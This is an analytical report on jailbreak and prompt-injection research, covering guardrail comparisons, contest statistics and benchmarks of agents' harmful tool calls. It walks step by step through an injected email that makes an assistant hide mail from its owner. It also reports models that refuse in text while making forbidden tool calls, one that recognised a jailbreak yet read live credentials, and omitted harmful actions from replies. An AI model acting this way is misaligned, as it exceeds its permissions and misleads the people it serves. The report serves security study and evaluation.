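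According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. The figure does not show how much of the additional blocked activity was harmful. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards inconvenience legitimate users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

Blocking defenders also harms security. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), guardrails on American models blocked the AI platform Hugging Face while it was analysing an attack on its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

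### Accounts, identity and bug bounties

A classifier that checks one conversation at a time will miss a harmful project spread across many innocuous conversations, so OpenAI also runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. A company can compare only the conversations it has kept, so longer data retention improves detection but reduces users' privacy. Monitoring also makes searching for a jailbreak riskier. Participants in Anthropic's last bounty test needed about 198,000 attempts to find a single serious weakness, and an attacker making even a fraction of those attempts from an ordinary account would risk suspension.

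Verified access helps because classifiers cannot determine from the text alone whether someone asking for an exploit has permission to test the target. OpenAI reserves its models' most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for "trusted defenders". This lets the company keep a strict threshold for everyone else, but it has to decide whom to trust, and a stolen or misused trusted account would give an attacker access to more capabilities than an ordinary one.

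Outside researchers can find weaknesses that all of these layers miss, but they need somewhere to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with concrete reporting routes for jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but only if the researcher has been accepted onto the programme and signed a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can use it without such an agreement and publish the findings after coordinating the timing with the company. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed Grok's developer about a universal jailbreak, with evidence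 that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received an automated reply.

### FAR.AI's comparison

Developers usually test their own safeguards using their own methods, so their results are hard to compare. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues, working with the nonprofit FAR.AI, ran the same attacks on flagship models from four companies.

The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, and another 500 chosen by an experienced attacker who knew which techniques tend to work. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The researchers first tested each combination on eight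 requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of a domain's requests, they tested it on 24 new ones, and if it again worked on at least half, they tested it on the domain's full set of 72. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the full set.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
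|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The researchers found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations unlocked at least one domain on Grok. The researchers found no universal jailbreaks for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Random search found more on Grok 4.5 than on its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

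The dollar figures come from a model of an attacker who tries combinations one at a time, testing each cheaply before confirming that it is reliable:

*cost ≈ c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R*

*c* is the average price of a query. Every combination gets 8 test queries, and the fraction *s* that passes gets 95 more, for a total of 103. *N* is the number of combinations and *W* is the sum of their chances of passing both stages, so the attacker has to try roughly *N / W* combinations. *R* raises the cost when the successful combinations are near-copies, since the attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find.

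If no combination works, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so the researchers set *W* to about 3, a standard statistical limit for a search that found nothing. The resulting $14,200 is a lower bound with 95% confidence, not a sum that anyone spent. It depends on the size of the search as well as the strength of the model, because more failed attempts would have raised it. The same bound applies to biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where random search also found nothing. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), wrongly implies that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every domain.

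The ranking of the models is more reliable than the prices. If the attacker skips the cheap first test, the median cost across domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini, but the order stays the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried. *aiXamine* (2026) reports a similar order from a different test on older models. Its scores for resisting jailbreaks, out of 100, were 98 for Claude 4.5, 90 for GPT-5, 78 for Grok 4.1 and 70 for Gemini 3.

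Timm and colleagues credit the two strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, in which several independent safeguards have to fail before harm gets through. They could test only the complete products, so they couldn't measure each layer's contribution. Other evidence supports their explanation. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its external safeguards, the model resisted jailbreaks only about as well as GPT-5.5. Sharma and colleagues measured the layers separately by replaying a sample of the bounty attacks. About 16% worked on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with it. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

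### What the test leaves out

The FAR.AI results understate what attackers can do, because the researchers used only fixed attacks. They excluded adaptive attacks, which query a model repeatedly and adjust to its answers. These cost more but work better against strong defences. In *aiXamine*, for example, Grok 4.1 scored 99 against one set of direct jailbreaks but 38 against PAIR, an adaptive attack. FAR.AI's automated graders also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had labelled, so the true counts may be higher. However, the researchers checked that answers were specific and relevant but not that they were correct, so some of the answers they counted may have been useless to an attacker.

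A fixed test can miss jailbreaks that experts find. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5, but experts at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found one. It worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* adds that the experts needed six hours to develop the jailbreak and that a configuration problem prevented them from verifying OpenAI's fix. If the fix worked, FAR.AI was testing a better-protected system than the one the institute broke.

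GPT-5.6 Sol's clean result warrants the same caution. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten the model to help with cyberattacks, but did not say who found it or when. The security vendor Penligent credits the UK institute with universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and appears to rely on OpenAI's system card of 9 July. That would place the discovery before FAR.AI tested the model. Either way, more determined attackers succeeded where combinations of public techniques failed.

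Newer models are not necessarily better at resisting attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that, under matched automated attacks, Fable 5.1 failed on 8.19% of individual requests, compared with 2.72% for Fable 5 and 5.76% for Opus 4.8.

### What "robust" can mean

Cunningham and colleagues state that no defence is perfectly robust. The useful measure is therefore how much time, money and skill it takes to break one. Xander Davies of the UK institute reported in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that his team had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. Seven hours is enough to deter casual misuse, but probably not a well-funded group.

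The effort needed to break a system is an imperfect measure of its safety. Once one attacker finds a universal jailbreak, anyone who receives a copy can use it with little effort until the developer notices and blocks it. A system that takes 30 hours to break and a day to repair may be safer than one that takes 100 hours to break and stays broken for months. Monitoring and bug bounties are most useful for shortening the time a jailbreak works. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and plans to keep searching while the model is in use.

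Attackers can also choose which model to attack. Strong guardrails on Fable 5 do little to stop someone who can get the same help from Grok 4.5 for an estimated $58. The guardrails mainly limit misuse of abilities that more easily broken models lack, so Anthropic has good reason to be strictest about software flaws that other widely available models cannot find.

Partial resistance is still useful against projects with many steps. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Assuming independence understates the attacker's chances, because a jailbreak that works at one step is likely to work at the next. This is why developers worry most about universal jailbreaks.

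Finally, a robustness figure means little without the rate of false refusals. A chatbot that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak, and Anthropic's prototype refused nearly half of requests. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies report their safeguards' performance on shared benchmarks alongside false-positive rates on harmless prompts. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have deliberately strict cyber filters, so buyers would need both numbers to tell how much of the added security came from better detection and how much from refusing more.

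## What a bypass can do once the model has tools

FAR.AI and Anthropic counted a jailbreak as successful when the chatbot gave a harmful answer. Such an answer does damage only when someone acts on it, which takes skill, time and the will to follow through.

Tools remove these barriers one at a time. In phishing, for example, a fraudster poses as a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money. A chatbot that can only write text may draft the message, but the fraudster still has to find addresses, send the messages and reply to anyone who answers. An agent with a search tool and an email account can do all of this. If the fraud needs software, a tool that runs code lowers the skill required, because the agent can read the error messages and correct the program. The agent can also work through the night. A person using an agent may have to decide only once to commit the fraud, without the many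 chances to back out that come with doing the work by hand.

Feedback from tools also makes long projects easier. In Sharma and colleagues' example, an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps had a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. Suppose an agent has the same 60% chance at each of ten steps in a software task, but can see when a step fails and try it up to three times. If the tries are independent, its chance at each step rises to 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, and its chance of finishing is about 52%. Retrying helps only where failure is visible. A program that crashes produces an error message, but a novice who follows bad chemistry instructions may never learn which step was wrong.

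Tools also create new opportunities to prevent harm. Software has to execute every call the model makes, so it can block a call or ask a person to approve it first, whereas instructions can't be withheld once the user has read them.

### Sorting tools by their effects

The possible damage depends on what the tools do, how easily someone can undo it and how far it can spread. For an assistant that serves one household, the main differences are these:

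| Effect | Example | Can the owner undo it? | What limits the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Searching mail | Nothing has changed, but nobody can take back a disclosed secret | What the account can open |
| Send | Emailing a contact, posting in public | Rarely, once someone has read it | The number of people the account can reach |
| Spend | Making a payment | Sometimes, if the bank acts in time | The balance and any payment limit |
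| Execute | Running code, deleting files | Only with a good backup | Every file and machine within reach |
| Move something physical | Opening a garage door | The door closes again, but someone may have come in | The connected devices |

A combination of tools can be more dangerous than any single tool. An assistant that can both read mail and send messages can leak a private document in seconds, before the owner notices. With only one of those abilities, it would have either few secrets to pass on or few ways to get them to an outsider.

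Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* gives three examples of what agents might do under attack: post passwords on social media, make directories public and erase home directories. A backup can restore an erased directory, but it can't make files private again once strangers have copied them. A con artist who deceives one employee gets into one mailbox, but an attack that works on one assistant may also work on many others that run on the same model.

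### When the user is the attacker

A user who jailbreaks their own assistant gains labour and skill. They can run a fraud on more people than they could write to by hand, or attempt a kind of attack they don't know how to carry out themselves. They get no new permissions. The assistant can send mail from their account and spend their money, but they could already do both.

State-backed hackers have sought this kind of help even from chatbots that only give advice. According to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, a suspected Chinese group was particularly interested in using Gemini for help with systems the group seemed not to know well, such as cloud infrastructure. An agent with tools could also carry out some of the steps it recommends.

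A user who bypasses a model's guardrails still needs a stolen password or a security flaw to get into other people's systems. They also have to use an account that the AI company can monitor and suspend, unless they run the model themselves.

### When a stranger uses the victim's permissions

Prompt injection can let an attacker use somebody else's permissions. In computer security, a program with legitimate authority is called a confused deputy when someone without that authority gets the program to misuse it. Suppose a shared program is allowed to write to a company's billing file. An employee who isn't allowed to change that file enters its name as the place to save some output, and the program overwrites the bills. The permission check succeeds because it covers only the program's permissions, not those of the employee who made the request.

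An assistant with tools can be confused in many more ways. The employee had to find one particular field that the program would misuse, but an assistant can take instructions in ordinary language from anything it reads. Suppose a stranger wants the household's assistant to hide an important email from its owner:

1. The stranger sends an email that looks like advertising but also contains instructions for an assistant. They need only the owner's address, and formatting can make the instructions invisible to the owner.
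2. Nothing happens until the owner asks whether any of the new mail is urgent. The model outputs a search call, and the harness runs it with the owner's credentials.
3. The harness adds the results to the model's context. The stranger's text is now in the same context as the owner's request, and the model may take it for an instruction, since it judges who is speaking partly by style.
4. If so, the model outputs the call the stranger wanted, such as one that marks the important email as read.
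5. The harness finds that the call is valid and executes it. The mail provider receives an ordinary request from an authorised account.
6. The model writes a summary that leaves out the important email. The owner sees a normal answer.

The stranger doesn't need the owner's password. A safety classifier that screens for weapons or malware may not stop the attack either, because marking an email as read is harmful here only because the owner didn't ask for it.

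Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a scenario much like this one in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The hidden email was about a contract deadline, and missing that deadline could cost the user money. The researchers deliberately chose harmful actions close to the agent's existing task. An assistant sorting mail has good reason to mark messages as read, so the harmful call doesn't stand out in a log.

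Some attacks combine features of both cases. A customer who types adversarial instructions to a company's support agent is the agent's user, but the agent acts with the company's permissions. If the agent can open every customer's records, a jailbreak can give that customer access to other customers' records.

### From demonstrations to contests

*Not what you've signed up for* (2023) gave the first systematic account of these attacks. It describes how an attacker can plant text in web pages, emails and images, trick a user into copying and pasting an injection, or use a short injection to make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The resulting harms include data theft, fraud, false summaries and an unusable assistant.

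The researchers also warned of injections that spread or persist. An assistant that reads and sends email could forward the hostile message to its owner's contacts, whose assistants could forward it again, like a computer worm. An assistant with long-term memory could save the injection there and read it again in later conversations. The attacker might not have to work out the details, because the models sometimes pursued a goal from a brief description. Greshake told MIT Technology Review that such a virus "runs entirely inside the ‘mind’ of the language model", so the attacker doesn't have to get the victim to run malicious code.

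These demonstrations used Bing's chatbot, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. They showed that the attacks were possible but gave little idea of how often they would work. In a later contest, held in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded, according to The Decoder. The violations included illegal financial transactions, and in one case an agent disclosed another patient's medical record.

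Dziemian and colleagues then analysed a contest on indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and sells security services, ran it with support from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them.

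The contest usually counted an attack only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the contest's conditions in about 53% of those, which gives the reported 8.5%. Opus 4.5's reply met them in only about 24% of the cases where it took the action, so it must have taken the action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its reported rate. The reported rates therefore understate the number of harmful actions, since a payment to a thief costs the owner the same whether or not the assistant mentions it.

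In other respects the contest favoured the attackers. They could see the conversation before writing their injection and knew which tool call they had to produce, whereas a stranger sending an email usually knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper limit on vulnerability to a single injection, though only for attacks that meet the contest's conditions. They did not test attackers who adapt over several turns.

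Forged reasoning was the most effective of the 27 attack strategies identified, with a 4.3% success rate. This fits the finding that models confuse text in the style of their own reasoning with their actual reasoning. Most models in the contest ran with reasoning switched off, so the result may not hold for the same models in normal use.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the contest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also describes its own tests of DeepSeek's models, which sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials more readily than leading American models did. In the contest, more capable models were not consistently safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

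### Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website of safety results that covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures indirect prompt injection. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on that test, with compromise rates of 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica, which relayed a TechCrunch report. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, did worst at 94.3%, and open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones.

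UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* explains these percentages as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks. A model therefore does equally badly on a test case whether one attack succeeds or all 15 do, and the percentages don't show what share of hostile emails would work. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, 11.4% of attempts on the same Nemotron model succeeded. That contest counted single attempts and used different challenges, so its figure doesn't contradict the 94.3%.

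Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and controls the findings, according to its launch announcement (Gray Swan, 2026). It also does private testing for the companies whose models it ranks. It keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the other benchmarks, yet its model came last on prompt injection, so the partnership does not seem to have helped its result. Google's own testing of Argon is consistent with Gray Swan's result. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi called the model's resistance to prompt injection "world class" based on Google's safety report, but criticised how the report selected some of its comparisons.

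### What 2.3% means across many targets

If each attack succeeds with probability *p* and the attacks are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is *(1 − p)^n*. The chance *P* that at least one succeeds is therefore

*P = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

The tracker gives *P* for *n* = 15. Solving for the chance per attack gives

*p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/15)*

For Argon, the success rate per attack is 1 − 0.977^(1/15), or about 0.16%. If an attacker could keep trying with that success rate, the chance of at least one success would be 14% within 100 attacks and 79% within 1,000.

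An attacker can also spread the attacks over many people. The table shows the expected number of successes against 10,000 people whose assistants run on the same model, have the same tools and read the hostile message.

| Model | Compromised within 15 attacks | Implied rate per attack | Successes with one attack per target | Successes with 15 attacks per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 0.16% | 16 | 230 |
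| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 0.17% | 17 | 250 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | 17% | 1,740 | 9,430 |

A 2.3% risk may be acceptable to one household, but a company that provides the assistant to 10,000 customers would have to plan for some successful attacks. Fifteen attacks on each customer would take 150,000 emails, which a spammer can send cheaply. In practice, fewer would reach the assistant, because spam filters would remove some and some people would never ask the assistant about their mail.

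### Where independence fails

The formula assumes that an attack's chance of success doesn't depend on whether earlier attacks failed. We can check this with tests that publish success rates for both one attempt and several. The security expert Schneier (2026) quotes such rates from a Gray Swan benchmark in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates from a Gray Swan test that used very strong attacks on an older model.

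| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

In every case, repeated attempts helped less than the formula predicts, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt succeeds 6% of the time in half of all situations and never in the rest. The average success rate is 3%, so the formula predicts a 37% chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts succeeds. The actual chance is 30%, because 15 attempts produce a success about 60% of the time in the vulnerable half and never in the other half.

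So working backwards from 15 attempts underestimates the chance of success on the first. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula converts 20.0% over 15 attempts to 1.5% per attempt, half the measured rate. Argon's rate for a single attack is therefore probably above 0.16%, and one email to each of 10,000 targets would probably succeed more than 16 times. The estimate of 230 avoids this problem because it comes directly from the measured 2.3%. It requires only that this rate hold on average across the targets.

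Attackers who adapt after each failure can succeed more often than those who use a fixed set of attacks. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a Cisco comparison of single prompts with conversations in which the attacker adapted to refusals. The success rate rose from about 18% to 73% on Gemini 3 Pro, and from the low single digits to nearly 25% on GPT-5.4. On the Claude models, it rose from the low single digits to between 11 and 16%. These were jailbreaks, in which the attacker sees every reply. A stranger who sends an email usually can't see the assistant's replies, but they can practise on their own copy of the same assistant until an attack works.

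Many assistants share a model, so the targets are also not independent. The expected number of successes may still be 230, but the outcome could be almost none or several thousand, depending on whether the attacker has found an injection that works widely. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the successful attacks, and at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten. At that rate, an attacker who had practised in advance could compromise about 5,000 of 10,000 identical targets with one email each. This is an extreme case, because real households differ more than reruns of one scenario do. Monitoring might also catch the repeated message.

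Some attacks work across models and tasks. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The rerun included 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and these worked 44 to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model.

### Why published rates differ

A model's measured resistance depends heavily on the test. In the benchmark *LivePI*, which delivers injections through realistic channels such as email and group chat, overall attack success rates ranged from 10.7 to 29.6% across five recent models. Developers also publish different kinds of results. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in 2026 and found that Anthropic reported results for four kinds of agent task, some with up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connected services. Google had published no injection results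 for the Gemini 3 models. Gray Swan's December changelog refers to version 2.0 of the injection benchmark, so even its own figures may not be comparable over time. Opus 5's 2.0% in July therefore doesn't show that it is safer than Argon.

A finished product can be safer than the model inside it. In tests of browser agents, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without additional protection, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. With Anthropic's Auto Mode, which scans incoming data for instructions and blocks dangerous actions, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. That is an improvement, but 129 scenarios are too few to prove that the risk is gone. If each scenario is an independent trial, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% is still consistent with this result.

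Schneier maintains that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A commenter on his post objected that the paper he cited was about jailbreaks, and that future models might separate trusted from untrusted text. The measured rates cannot settle that dispute, but they differ widely between currently available models.

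### The open-weight objection

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its refusals for a few dollars and connect it to tools, so strict guardrails on commercial agents may seem pointless.

The objection is strong when the user is the attacker. Such a user has their own accounts and permissions, so they can use any sufficiently capable model. If they run the model themselves, no company can monitor their requests or suspend them. Guardrails on a commercial agent still matter for tasks that the available open models do poorly, and they deter people who don't want to set up their own system. Both advantages shrink as open models improve and become easier to run.

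The argument that guardrails matter little because attackers can run a model without them is much weaker for prompt injection. An attacker's own model has no access to the household's mail, payments or front door. To use the victim's permissions, the attacker has to go through the assistant the victim already uses, so that assistant's resistance to injection matters.

Open-weight models can increase this risk for people who use them. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told TechCrunch that anyone who hosts an open-weight model themselves needs to know that the model has reasonable protections by default, since they may have no others. An attacker can download the same model and practise attacks on it without limit, and no provider will see the failed attempts.

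That practice is less useful against the strongest closed models. Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks that had succeeded against the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B. None worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25 to 64% worked on more vulnerable models.

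## Refusals in chat that do not carry over to tool calls

When a user asks an agent to do something harmful, the first obstacle is often the model's trained refusal. Developers have mostly taught and tested refusal on written answers. Since 2024, researchers have been checking whether a model that refuses a request in chat also refuses it when it has tools to carry it out. Often it doesn't, though the rate depends heavily on the model, the system prompt and what the researchers count as a harmful call.

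### The first tests, in 2024

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks for agents, or 440 including variants, in 11 categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task requires two to eight different tools, usually in a particular sequence. In one, the user asks the agent to find someone on the dark web who makes fake passports and to email them an order. The tools are imitations, so the search function returns invented addresses and the email function sends nothing.

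The benchmark scores both whether the agent refuses and how much of the task it completes. For the passport task, software checks that the agent called the right functions in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only whether the email asks for a passport. Scoring completion matters because a jailbreak can make a model compliant but less capable, as some disguises did to Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's tests.

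Leading models complied with many of the tasks without any jailbreak. Mistral Large 2 had a harm score of 82.2% when asked directly, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025). A jailbreak template written for chatbots also worked on agents after minor changes, and the jailbroken agents could still complete multi-step tasks. *Helpful to a Fault* later reported that agents completed substantially more of the AgentHarm scenarios when an attacker adopted a harmless persona and spread the task over several turns.

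AgentHarm has no chat version of its tasks, so a high score could mean that a model refuses too little in chat as well. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser and compared the agents with the same models working as chatbots. A chat request might ask for the text of an email that persuades someone to reveal their social security number, while the browser version asks the agent to send the email to a particular address.

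GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security*. The published version of the browser study, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, adds that after people reworded the requests, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100 tasks and an o1-preview agent attempted 63. The survey also cites Saha and colleagues, who found that placing a model inside a coding agent multiplied the jailbreak success rate by 1.6 on average. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

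### Refusing and acting in the same run

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six newer models in February 2026. They gave each model simulated tools for six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field had seven scenarios in which a user sought restricted data, two of which used no jailbreak technique. Software checked every tool call against fixed rules and searched the model's final message for refusal wording. The benchmark is named after its GAP measure, which counts the runs in which the model refuses in text but also makes a forbidden call. In one pharmaceutical scenario, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols, yet it had called the functions that query and export the restricted data.

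The researchers also varied the system prompt. The neutral version told the model to use its tools to help the user. A safety version also told it to check that each call was authorised and to explain any refusal instead of proceeding. A third version urged the model to call tools proactively. The table gives the percentage of runs without a forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral | Safety instructions | Encouraged to use tools | Range in points |
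|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 45 |

A company that tested GPT-5.2 only with the safety instructions would therefore get a very misleading idea of how it behaves under a prompt that encourages tool use. DeepSeek is the exception. For reasons nobody has explained, encouragement to use tools made it call fewer of them, which left it fewer chances to make a forbidden call.

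Even with the safety instructions, 219 of roughly 4,500 runs (about 5%) combined a refusal in text with a forbidden call. These runs came from every model, and nearly half were in the legal scenarios. The rate is higher as a share of text refusals. When the system prompt encouraged GPT-5.2 to use tools, 211 of its 266 text refusals (79%) accompanied a forbidden call. With the safety instructions, this share ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek.

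The software scored the message the model wrote after its last tool call, so in some of these runs the model may have fetched a record and then declined to reveal it. In a real hospital, the query could still break the rules, but the user would not get the data. Cartagena and Teixeira separately counted runs in which the final message contained private data. For GPT-5.2, this happened in 46% of runs with the neutral prompt and 19% with the safety instructions.

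Claude's lead comes largely from not calling tools at all. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool call in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24% of the time. This comparison understates the differences between the models, because in four of the six fields any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so making no call was the right response to those requests.

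Some of the written reasoning shows that a model can recognise an attack and still comply. In one infrastructure scenario, Claude identified the user's role-play as a jailbreak in its reasoning and concluded that it should not play along. It then called a tool to read four sets of live credentials, on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. This fits the earlier evidence that models can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

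In that run, runtime rules enforced by software outside the model did block the calls. The researchers used such rules in a third of their runs to stop forbidden calls and remove private data from results. With the neutral prompt, the rules reduced leaks by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model, but had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls. The experiment could have missed a deterrent effect smaller than about 10 points. It also gave the models little chance to be deterred, because a model discovered the rules only when the software denied a call, and that attempt already counted.

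### The same intent with and without tools

Cartagena and Teixeira scored text and tool calls in the same run, so they couldn't tell whether a model would have refused the request in an ordinary chat. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) added that comparison in *Behavior Beyond Text*. Their 2,304 prompts form 768 groups of three, half of them harmful and half benign. Each group expresses one intent as a chat request without tools, a request with tools, and a request with tools and added pressure, such as a claim to be a senior doctor with override access.

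The prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law. In each field, the model has five tools for tasks such as starting a wire transfer, retrieving a patient's record or changing a grade. Each of the 20 tools has a rule that defines a forbidden action. A call breaks the rule if, for example, it requests protected data, omits a required approval, sends private data to an unapproved recipient or contains a term such as "bypass".

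The main measure is conditioned divergence, the share of requests refused in chat whose tool-enabled twin produces an unsafe call:

*D = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (all requests refused in chat)*

The measure counts only requests that the model refused in chat, so a model can't score well or badly simply by refusing more or less often in text. Qwen3-14B did worst. It refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat, or 75%. When it had tools, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, so *D* is 52%. Added pressure raised *D* to 66%.

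The published rates are also enough to work out what happened to the requests each model had *not* refused in chat. The table covers the version with tools but no added pressure.

| Model | Refused in chat, of 384 | Unsafe call among those refused | Unsafe call among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 289 | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 167 | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 292 | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 243 | 13% | 24% |
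| Command R 7B | 256 | 10% | 14% |

All five models were less likely to make an unsafe tool call for requests they refused in chat. Llama was roughly half as likely to do so, but Qwen was only slightly less likely, so someone who tested Qwen only in chat would have learned almost nothing about which harmful requests it would carry out with tools.

Command R's 10% is less reassuring than it looks because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on just 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so a company that needs an assistant that uses tools might not choose it. Across the five models, 73% to 100% of the calls made in response to harmful requests broke a rule.

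Added pressure had little effect on three of the five models, which suggests that the gap doesn't depend on clever jailbreaks. Safety instructions in the system prompt helped all five, but unevenly. Compared with a neutral system prompt, they reduced divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

The study can't show that the tools themselves caused the gap, because the wording of the prompts also changed. The prompts with tools name a specific tool to use, while the chat prompts don't mention tools. Refusals are sensitive to wording even in ordinary chat, so two chat versions of one request could also get different answers. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of mentioning them in the prompt.

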